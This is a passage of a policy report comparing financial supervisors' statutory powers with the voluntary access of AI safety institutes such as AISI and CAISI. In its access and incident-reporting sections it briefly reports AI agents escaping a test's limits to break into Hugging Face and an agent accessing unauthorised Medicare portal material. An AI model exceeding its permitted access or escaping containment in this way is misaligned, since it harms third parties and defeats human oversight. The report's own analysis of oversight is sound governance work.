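# The legal powers that national AI safety institutes lack and financial supervisors have

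## Financial supervisors and AI safety institutes: what each was set up to do

A financial supervisor is a public authority that licenses banks or securities firms, checks their conduct and can correct or punish it. An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Financial supervisors have existed for well over a century, while the first AI safety institutes date from November 2023. Both employ specialists to examine private companies' activities that could harm many people outside those companies. A bank that refuses its supervisor access breaks the law and may lose its licence, whereas a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can legally refuse to show a model to the British or American institute.

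Those two institutes lack statutory power, which is authority that a legislature gives a public body by passing an act, and that a firm must obey whether or not it agrees. They have expertise, a place inside government and whatever access they can negotiate.

### Why states supervise banks and securities firms

A bank must repay its depositors on demand, but the mortgages and business loans it makes with their money are repaid over years, so even a sound bank cannot pay everyone at once. Depositors who suspect trouble have good reason to withdraw before others do, and their withdrawals can cause the bank to fail. The damage then spreads to other banks that lent to the failed one or hold similar loans. Governments respond with deposit insurance and emergency lending from the central bank. Under these protections, the bank's owners keep the profit from a risky loan while the public bears part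 of the loss. Depositors whose money the state guarantees have little reason to monitor what the bank does with it, so someone else has to.

Securities firms (brokers, fund managers, exchanges) raise a different worry, which is that people put their savings into shares and bonds whose value depends on facts the seller knows and the buyer does not. Supervisors of these firms mostly want honest dealing, meaning truthful disclosure, safekeeping of clients' assets and no trading on inside information.

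Financial regulation involves three jobs. Rule-making sets requirements for every firm of a given kind, supervision continually checks particular firms, and enforcement makes a firm change its conduct through orders, penalties or loss of its licence.

A rule about capital shows how a supervisor's jobs connect. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses first. Under the international minimum, a bank needs top-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets on that measure and reports £5 billion of this capital, which meets the minimum. The supervisor then carries out an examination, which is its own inspection of a firm's records, systems and staff, and which the firm may not refuse. Examiners read the loan files and conclude that borrowers will never repay £1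 billion that the bank still counts as good. Capital falls to £4 billion, below the £4.5 billion minimum, and the bank is in breach. Nobody could have learned this from the bank's own report. The finding would be of limited use if the supervisor could not then order the bank to raise money or stop paying dividends.

Five authorities matter most for the comparison with AI. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Parliament divided the work between them in the Financial Services Act 2012. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury that dates from 1863, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the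 central bank, supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934 after the crash of 1929, oversees brokers, investment advisers, exchanges and the disclosures of listed companies. All five write rules, supervise firms and take enforcement action.

### From Bletchley Park to a network of ten

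*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology established the institute on 2 November 2023, according to *Established AI Safety Institute*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

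The United States announced its own institute at about the same time. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised in a statement attached to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. Japan set up an institute in February 2024.

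At a second summit, in Seoul, governments issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024, and Raimondo announced a network of these separate bodies, as TIME reported. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the Seoul Statement as the network's founding document. Italy and Germany had signed it and looked like potential members, but the American government confirmed in September that Kenya would take the last place.

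The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and describes the network's members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Political scientists would call it a transgovernmental network, meaning that agencies of different states cooperate regularly without a treaty body above them.

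### What the institutes do

The British institute's main work is testing AI models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) states its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and lists four things for it to examine first. The first is whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The second is effects on society, such as manipulation and bias. The third is the safeguards that developers put around their models, which the institute would try to break. The fourth is abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

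Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, the testing of a model before its public release. The developer gives the institute access, and the institute's staff set the model tasks and record how far it gets. CAISI, the American centre, is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It often receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards can make a model refuse dangerous questions that it could otherwise answer, so testers who see only the refusals learn little about what the model can do. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

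The institutes also do research and write guidance. AISI has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. In 2024, the American institute drafted guidelines on managing the risk of people misusing powerful models. Not every institute does all of this. Araujo and colleagues found that Japan's institute had announced it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations. In October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations.

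Testing of this sort resembles the part of a bank supervisor's job in which examiners read loan files. The guidance resembles rule-making, except that it is not binding. The institutes have no equivalent of a supervisor's enforcement powers. The UK government said at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not aim to designate any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

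### An office inside a ministry

The institutes lack these powers because of how they were set up. A minister can hire researchers, give them a budget and have them sign agreements with companies. Requiring a company to answer questions or allow inspections takes a new act of the legislature or a power conferred by an earlier one. Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. Its founding document was a policy paper that a minister presented to Parliament, and Parliament did not legislate. In the United States, the Commerce Secretary designated CAISI as industry's main contact point for testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the body's newest name, describes both its agreements with developers and the standards it helps industry write as voluntary.

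Politicians in both countries have proposed to put the institutes into law, but an act can give a body permanence and a budget without giving it any power over companies. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the American centre into law and authorise its funding. The centre had no statute of its own at that point. The British government once promised AISI a "statutory footing". The Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. In November 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still found that AISI could not compel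 companies to share models and relied on their goodwill.

### Whether the lack of power was a strength

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and listed "no regulatory powers" among their shared fundamental characteristics, alongside technical staff within government and a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI. They saw two advantages in this lack of powers. An agency that makes binding decisions has to follow procedures that keep those decisions fair and open, which slows it down in a field that changes fast. Regulating such an economically important industry also draws political fights that a research body can avoid.

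Both points are plausible, but the study presents them as opinion, after less than a year's experience with three young institutes. American car safety fits poorly with the view that testers do better without powers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this with the voluntary arrangements for AI.

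Araujo and colleagues also thought that belonging to government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused to cooperate voluntarily risked stronger enforcement later. This is in tension with their own argument. If so, the institutes were relying on the legislature's power to pass a law, which they did not have themselves. That leverage lasts only as long as companies expect a law to be passed.

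By late 2026 some legislators no longer thought the arrangement was enough. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable but points to the limits of relying on goodwill. A developer is still free to release a model that AISI has never seen, to leave an incident unreported, and to go ahead as planned when AISI judges a model less safe than the company does. A bank supervisor has legal powers to deal with the equivalent problems at a bank. In the example of the £1 billion of bad loans, a body in AISI's position could only read the loan files the bank chose to send and give the bank its opinion.

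### The powers side by side

Financial supervisors have six legal powers that AI safety institutes lack. Licensing means deciding who may do business and being able to withdraw that permission. Demanding information means asking questions that the firm must answer. Entering and examining means carrying out an examination in the sense given above. Ordering changes means telling a firm what it must do or stop doing. Fining includes asking a court to impose the penalty. Exchanging secrets abroad means passing a firm's confidential information to a foreign counterpart.

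| Power | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | Bank supervisor | Securities supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demand information | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter and examine | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Order changes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange secrets abroad | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

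The bank column combines the PRA with the American banking agencies, and the securities column combines the FCA with the SEC. "Partly" marks powers that are limited in different ways. AISI and CAISI can share what they learn with foreign partners, but only within voluntary arrangements and ordinary law. The AI Office may share information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. It can also insist on evaluating a model, which is a narrower power than a bank examiner's access to a whole firm.

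The AI Office is the exception among the network's members because it regulates as well as doing much of what an institute does, including testing. Araujo and colleagues set it apart from the first wave for this reason. The Office is part of the European Commission, which formally holds the regulatory powers under the EU's AI Act of 2024.

### What a network might verify

Verification means establishing, with stated confidence, whether a party does what it has committed to do. The UK government saw a verification problem in 2023, when most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them and no outsider could check the results. Testing by an institute partly solves this problem for models that developers hand over. It is much less clear what an institute could establish about a model it never receives, or about a safeguard that the developer changes after the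 test.

Joining ten AI institutes in a network does not by itself give them the powers they lack. Financial supervisors also work through transgovernmental networks, the Basel Committee for banks and the International Organization of Securities Commissions for securities markets, and neither network can fine anyone. Their agreements take effect because the members have implementation power, the legal ability to carry out domestically what the network has agreed. Among the founding members of the AI network, the AI Office has a good deal of this power, while AISI and CAISI, which do the most testing of frontier models, have almost none. Which claims about the companies they study, if any, can institutes with so little power verify?

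## Getting access to firms, records and models

AI safety institutes need access to models because they can verify very little about one they have never tested. Legislatures gave financial supervisors a right of entry to firms long ago and have since added detail to it. The institutes instead have agreements with developers, and in September 2026 the British institute did not get access to a major new model because the developer did not offer it.

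### A bank examination from start to finish

Examiners of American national banks get their powers from section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, which descends from an act of 1864. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, appoints the examiners, and the section gives each of them power "to make a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". It does not limit them to listed subjects, so an examiner who arrives to look at mortgages can go on to inspect the bank's computer systems without new permission. Examiners may also question the bank's officers and agents under oath, so a deliberate lie can be perjury, and they must give the Comptroller a full report on the bank's condition.

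Because a bank might hide bad business in a sister company, examiners may look into its affiliates (roughly, companies under the same control) as far as needed to see how their dealings affect the bank. If an affiliate refuses to let them in, the bank itself owes up to $5,000 for each day of the refusal and can forfeit its "rights, privileges, and franchises". For a large bank, the daily penalty is trivial, and the serious threat is losing the right to be a bank.

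Congress also set how often banks must be examined. The U.S. Code's *Administration of Corporation* (2021), section 1820 of the same title, requires the responsible agency to carry out "a full-scope, on-site examination" of every bank with federally insured deposits at least once in each 12-month period. The interval can be 18 months if a bank has less than $3 billion in assets and ample capital, was found well managed and in good condition at its last examination, faces no formal enforcement proceeding, and has not come under new control in the past year. The agencies extended the longer cycle to more banks in 2018, after Congress allowed it, according to a joint release from the OCC (2018) and other agencies.

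Examiners come on a fixed timetable every year, whatever the bank has been doing, so a visit does not imply suspicion and the bank cannot postpone it when it would rather not be examined.

A supervisor learns little about a very large bank from a yearly visit, because the bank's risks can change within days. The OCC and the Federal Reserve have long had teams that each supervise a single large bank all year. The OCC's resident examiners are employed by the OCC but have desks at the bank, and they routinely read its internal reports and meet its managers.

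A separate criminal law protects these examinations. The U.S. Code's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023), section 1517 of title 18, sets a prison term of up to five years for anyone who "corruptly obstructs or attempts to obstruct" a federal examination. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, so a banker does not commit this crime merely by arguing with an examiner or being slow to find a file.

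Prosecutors use this law. K&L Gates' *Obstructing Bank Examinations Is a Costly Crime* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, describes a guilty plea to obstruction by the American subsidiary of a large Dutch bank. Around the same time, an American bank agreed to pay more than $610 million after it capped the number of transactions its staff would review for money laundering and concealed the cap from the OCC. Both banks deceived examiners who had the legal right to look, so a right of entry does not guarantee that a supervisor finds what matters. But it makes hiding things a crime and gives examiners repeated chances to find them.

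A developer that lied to CAISI might break the general federal law against false statements to government agencies, but it is free not to answer.

### Records, notices and hired experts

Securities supervisors work more from documents. *Records and reports*, section 78q of title 15 of the U.S. Code, lets the SEC examine the records of brokers, exchanges and similar firms "at any time, or from time to time", with no yearly cycle. A parallel provision of the Code covers all the records that investment companies are legally required to keep. The right to inspect thus depends on an earlier duty to keep records. An SEC examiner who asks a broker for last March's orders knows that the broker should have them. Neither AISI nor CAISI can require a developer to keep its training logs or the results of its own tests, let alone to produce them.

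The PRA and the FCA, two British financial regulators, get their powers to demand information from *Powers to gather information* (2021), a group of sections in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Under section 165, either regulator may send an authorised firm (one with permission to do business) a written notice that names information or documents, and the firm must produce them within a reasonable period. An officer with written authorisation may demand them "without delay". The regulator can require the firm to have the information verified, and can send the same demand to other companies in the firm's group. It may ask only for what it reasonably needs for its functions, so a firm has grounds to object to a broader demand.

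Section 166 helps a regulator that lacks the staff or expertise to investigate for itself. Suppose a bank moves its customers' accounts to a new computer system and thousands of people cannot reach their money. The regulator may require the bank to commission a report on what happened from a "skilled person", or may appoint one directly. If the bank makes the appointment, the regulator must nominate or approve the person. The bank and any suppliers that worked on the matter must give the expert all reasonable help, and a court can order them to comply.

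These powers are worded broadly enough to cover activities that did not exist when they were drafted. The phrase "all the affairs of the bank" covered paper ledgers in the nineteenth century and covers trading software now. A legislature could write a similar clause for AI developers without first settling which tests matter most. Researchers disagree about that, and the answer changes from year to year.

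### What developers have agreed to

CAISI gets access by signing agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, but it does not list Meta, which also trains advanced models. The OCC's list, by contrast, includes every national bank, because none can exist without an OCC charter.

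A month later President Trump signed an executive order that set up a more formal but still voluntary procedure. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government.

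By its own terms, the order also does not authorize a compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not mention CAISI. It involves NIST, CAISI's parent body, only by requiring the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

The order's period of up to 30 days was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Because the order says "up to", a developer that offers only two days still complies. The government's AI security framework may contain fuller terms, but the administration had declined to publish it by 9 September, when Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups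 on the left and the right were asking for its release.

AISI's agreements work in much the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let it test models early. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that in August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, claimed Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Outsiders have trouble checking this. When a member of Parliament asked in January whether other developers had matched the early access that Google DeepMind gave for its Gemini 3 model, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested.

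Access to a model can mean several things, and the developer's choices about it largely determine what a test can establish. If testers receive the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model, they can run it without the developer watching, examine its internal workings and retrain it to see what a thief could do with it. Otherwise, they send questions to the developer's computers and read the answers. They can still discover many dangerous abilities this way, but they have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the company will release. The June order promises access but doesn't specify whether testers will receive the weights or whether the developer will lower the safeguards, as developers often choose to do for CAISI.

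Models that a company uses only internally are a larger gap. The order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so they never begin for a model that stays inside the company. Yet some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before any release. In July, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Bank examiners, by contrast, can inspect a risky trading desk even if it serves no customers.

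### Britain and Claude Mythos 5.1

The British arrangement seemed to be working in the summer of 2026. On 16 June a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and did not give AISI access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and the company had given access to similar American bodies. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of organisations in the United States. It added that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός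 Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as also arguing that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

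This defence is partly reasonable, since nobody needs to test every minor update. But an institute that has not seen a model cannot easily judge whether it is a jump in capability, because it has to rely on what the developer publishes. A government testing body exists partly so that the public does not have to rely on that. De Zoete also claimed pre-release access only to some of the most capable models, whereas Narayan had spoken in August of almost every frontier model.

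Byrne's committee also had trouble getting access to the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute, heard nothing definite until that week, and was then offered a date when its members were away.

The dispute grew after 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.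 OpenAI declined to comment.

On 12 October Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had spent several weeks talking to the American government and the companies to "retain access" to models before release. But LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it.

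Much of this is still unconfirmed. The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed officials on both sides of the Atlantic, though the British confirmation makes it fairly strong. LBC states that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, while Mint reports only that the company appears to have followed it. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story. It is also unclear whether OpenAI held back Sol or Luna. The Indian Express points out that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not list all the models the institute was testing in October, and the one he named comes from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report.

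The official's account of a settled policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable, and then to GPT-6 Astra. It could still be true if American testers went first each time and finished quickly. Alternatively, because developers that join the June order's framework choose their early partners together with the government, Washington may have treated AISI as one more partner to approve or refuse. The September request would then be an ordinary use of the order.

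On any of these accounts, a foreign government could apparently have AISI left out just by asking. Financial law requires foreign firms to give supervisors access as a condition of entering the market. Under the same American statute that sets the yearly cycle, a foreign bank's subsidiary cannot obtain federal deposit insurance unless the parent gives "a written binding commitment" to let examiners look into its affiliates. The parent is outside American territory, but it agrees in advance because it wants American depositors. Britain has attached no such condition to selling AI models there.

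The episode offers some evidence for the voluntary approach. By the government's account, AISI was testing the latest models again within six weeks of the Mythos 5.1 launch, through diplomacy rather than an act of Parliament or a court case. But a delay of weeks matters for an institute whose main work is testing models before release. By 12 October, Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna had been out for 20 days. Narayan did not claim the arrangement was secure. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

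### Telling the government when something goes wrong

Supervisors also require firms to report problems, because examiners cannot find every problem themselves. Since 2022 an American bank has had to notify its main federal regulator of a serious computer incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after deciding that one has happened. An incident is serious if it materially disrupts the bank's services, is likely to do so, or threatens the financial system. The bank does not have to know the cause by then. The regulator wants early notice because other banks may be using the same software.

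OpenAI took much longer to report an incident in Australia. One of its agents was looking for information about public spending on medicines when it accessed material it was not authorised to see on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August 2026 and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month. His government found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical records and no evidence of a wider compromise, according to The Tribune.

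The two numbers are not fully comparable. The banking rule concerns damage to the bank's own operations, and the 36 hours start when the bank concludes that an incident qualifies, which may be some time after the first unusual log entry. If a bank's software accidentally got into a government website without harming the bank, the bank might not have to notify its supervisor within 36 hours. A deadline copied from banking would therefore not cover the Medicare case. A rule for AI developers would have to cover harm that their systems do to other people and specify which government to notify first when a company in California affects a website in Canberra.

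On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the break-in at Hugging Face. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. In his October speech Narayan promised procedures for containing incidents that involve AI agents and for supporting the people they affect, but these procedures are useful only after someone has told the government about an incident.

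### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Taken at face value, this is better access than AISI or CAISI usually describes. An evaluator with that access could watch a model during training, read the internal discussion of a failed test and see systems the company never intends to release.

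The arrangement looks like that of the OCC's resident examiners, who are also outside specialists working inside firms, but it differs in who controls the specialists. The Comptroller hires the examiners and sets their pay. Charges on the banks fund the examiners, but the Comptroller sets those charges, and a bank cannot pay less because it disliked its last report. A bank cannot dismiss an examiner, and the examiner's report goes to the Comptroller whether or not the bank agrees with it.

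No statute settles who appoints the embedded evaluators, who pays them, who can end the arrangement or who receives their findings. A contract between the company and the evaluators or their employer has to set these terms. A generous contract might give the evaluators a fixed term, outside funding and a right to publish, but the company would have to agree to it. Independent testers already face a mild version of this problem. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gets early access from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hatheway notes that it also receives computing credits from the companies it works with. This does not show that METR's findings are lenient, but it does mean that a company could make METR's work harder without breaking any rule.

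The British skilled person may be a closer model for the embedded evaluator than the resident examiner is. Like an embedded evaluator, a skilled person is a private expert who may work at the firm's expense, but the regulator must approve the choice and receives the report, and the firm must cooperate. An embedded evaluator working under those terms would do a supervisor's work without joining a supervisor's staff. If a public body agreed to receive the reports, the companies could write most of the terms into a contract, but not the regulator's power to seek a court order when a firm stops cooperating.

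People stationed in one company for years may come to see it as its managers do. American law partly addresses this by barring a bank's senior examiner from taking a job with that bank for a year after leaving the agency. An AI evaluator who hopes to work for the company they evaluate, or for another AI company, faces whatever restriction their contract contains.

### Powers held elsewhere in government

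The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, can legally compel companies, including AI developers, to hand over documents and answer questions in writing. On 30 September 2026 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC's legal remit covers how companies treat customers and competitors, so its demands may not extend to a CAISI tester's questions about a model's ability to write an attack on a power grid.

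The American government has also used compulsion over models directly. According to Business Standard, it blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government could evidently stop a release, though not through CAISI.

Britain may already have a limited power over AI developers that it does not use. Section 165A, which supplements the PRA's ordinary power to demand information from financial firms, lets it send a notice demanding information from a company that provides services to those firms. The PRA must believe that the service, or its failure, would pose "a serious threat to the stability of the UK financial system". Except in urgent cases, it must first warn the company, give reasons and hear its reply. If enough banks ran their payments or fraud checks on one developer's model, that developer could in principle receive such a notice.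 The PRA could then ask about outages and security, but not about whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator with power to compel access for that purpose, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

For a little over a year, the United States required companies to report on the frontier models they were training. President Biden imposed this duty by executive order in October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies training very large models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their weights and what their own safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first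 day back in office. He could do so without Congress because Congress had never voted on the duty. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct.

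## Acting on findings: licences, orders and penalties

When an examiner finds a fault at a bank, the supervisor usually notifies the bank in writing and sets a deadline for fixing it. If the bank misses the deadline, the supervisor can take a series of legal measures, the last of which is closing the bank. An AI safety institute can also write to a developer about a fault in a model, but it has no legal power to act if the developer disagrees.

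### What a bank's supervisor can order

Suppose examiners find that too many employees at a large American bank can change the software that sends its payments. They record the fault as a "matter requiring attention", in which they set out what is wrong, what the bank must do and by when. They can do this without a court or a hearing. The bank's directors receive the finding, and the examiners return to check whether the bank has fixed the fault.

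The fault may also lower the bank's rating. The agencies score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market prices, and give it an overall score. Banks are not allowed to reveal their scores, partly because news of a bad one could start a run. A bad score makes deposit insurance more expensive and can stop a bank from buying a competitor.

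Most of a bank supervisor's corrective powers come from section 1818 of title 12 of the U.S. Code. If a bank does not correct a poor rating for assets, management, earnings or liquidity, the supervisor may treat the weakness as an "unsafe or unsound practice", the statute's general term for imprudent banking and a ground for a cease-and-desist order.

A cease-and-desist order requires a bank to stop doing something and can also require it to repair the damage. The supervising agency serves a notice of charges, normally holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later, and may issue the order if the evidence supports the charges. Banks often consent to the order instead. The order can limit the bank's growth, make it sell assets or cancel contracts, or require it to hire managers whom the agency approves. In 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after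 the bank's staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The limit stayed in place until June 2025.

If a bank's practice is likely to weaken it or harm its depositors before a hearing can be held, the agency can issue a temporary order that binds the bank on delivery. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to lift the order. The agency can also issue a temporary order when a bank's records are so incomplete that examiners cannot work out its financial condition, and so cannot tell whether something is wrong.

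An agency can also remove the people responsible. It must show that the person committed misconduct, that the misconduct harmed the bank or its depositors or benefited the person, and that the person was dishonest or showed a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Removal normally bars the person from every federally insured bank and credit union, and knowingly breaking the ban is a crime. The agency can start a case up to six years after a manager leaves, so a manager cannot avoid a ban just by resigning.

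A bank can ask a federal appeals court to review an order it did not consent to, although the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, can step in when another banking agency does too little. It can recommend action to that agency and may take the action itself if the agency does not respond adequately within 60 days.

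### A 60-day violation at a large bank

Section 1818 also provides for three tiers of money penalties, with daily maximums that Congress set at $5,000, $25,000 and $1 million and later required agencies to raise with inflation. The current figures appear in the Federal Reserve's *Rules of Practice for Hearings* (2025) and the OCC's *Notification of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025). They did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025. The White House budget director told agencies in a memorandum to keep the 2025 levels (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

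Take a bank with $300 billion in assets that breaks a rule for 60 days.

| Tier | What the agency must show | Daily maximum | Maximum for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The bank broke a law, an order, a written condition or a written agreement | $12,567 | $754,020 |
| Second | A violation, reckless unsafe practice or breach of duty that forms part of a pattern, causes more than minimal loss or brings a gain | $62,829 | $3,769,740 |
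| Third | The bank acted knowingly, and knowingly or recklessly caused a substantial loss or gain | $2,513,215 | $150,792,900 |

For banks, the third tier also has a limit of 1% of total assets per day, and the lower of the two limits applies. For this bank, 1% is $3 billion, so the dollar limit applies. The percentage limit applies only to banks with less than about $251 million in assets.

If the bank earns $3 billion a year, the first-tier maximum is a little over two hours' profit, the second about 11 hours' and the third about 18 days'. The agency must consider the bank's good faith, its record and the gravity of the violation before it sets the amount, and it can charge several violations at once. A large bank could still treat a first-tier penalty as a minor expense, but a limit on its growth or the removal of its chief executive would be much harder to absorb.

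### Losing insurance, and the steps that follow from falling capital

The FDIC's board can end a bank's deposit insurance after notice and a hearing, and it may not delegate that decision to staff. Existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years so that customers have time to move their money, but new deposits are not insured. If the bank is a national bank, the Comptroller must then appoint the FDIC as receiver to take it over and wind it up.

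All these measures are discretionary. In 1991, after a decade in which supervisors had let many failing savings institutions stay open, Congress added measures triggered by a bank's capital level. The stated aim of the law, section 1831o of the same title (reproduced in govinfo's *Prompt corrective action*), is to protect the deposit insurance fund. The OCC's version for national banks, in the eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action*, sorts banks into five categories, from "well capitalized" to "critically undercapitalized".

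If the bank in the earlier example, whose capital fell to 4% of its risk-weighted assets, were American, it would be classed as "undercapitalized". It would have to stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, generally within 45 days. Below 3%, its supervisor would have to consider harsher steps, such as forcing it to sell shares, and the bank would need permission to pay bonuses to its senior executives. Once a bank's tangible equity (roughly, shareholders' money without items such as goodwill) falls to 2% of total assets, the supervisor normally has 90 days to put it into receivership or similar control. The supervisor has some discretion to delay this "mandatory resolution", under conditions covered in the FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022).

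Nobody could write such a rule for AI models today, because no measure of a model's danger is as widely accepted as a capital ratio. A legislature could still adopt a simpler version that specifies what must happen after a serious incident.

### Why the licence matters

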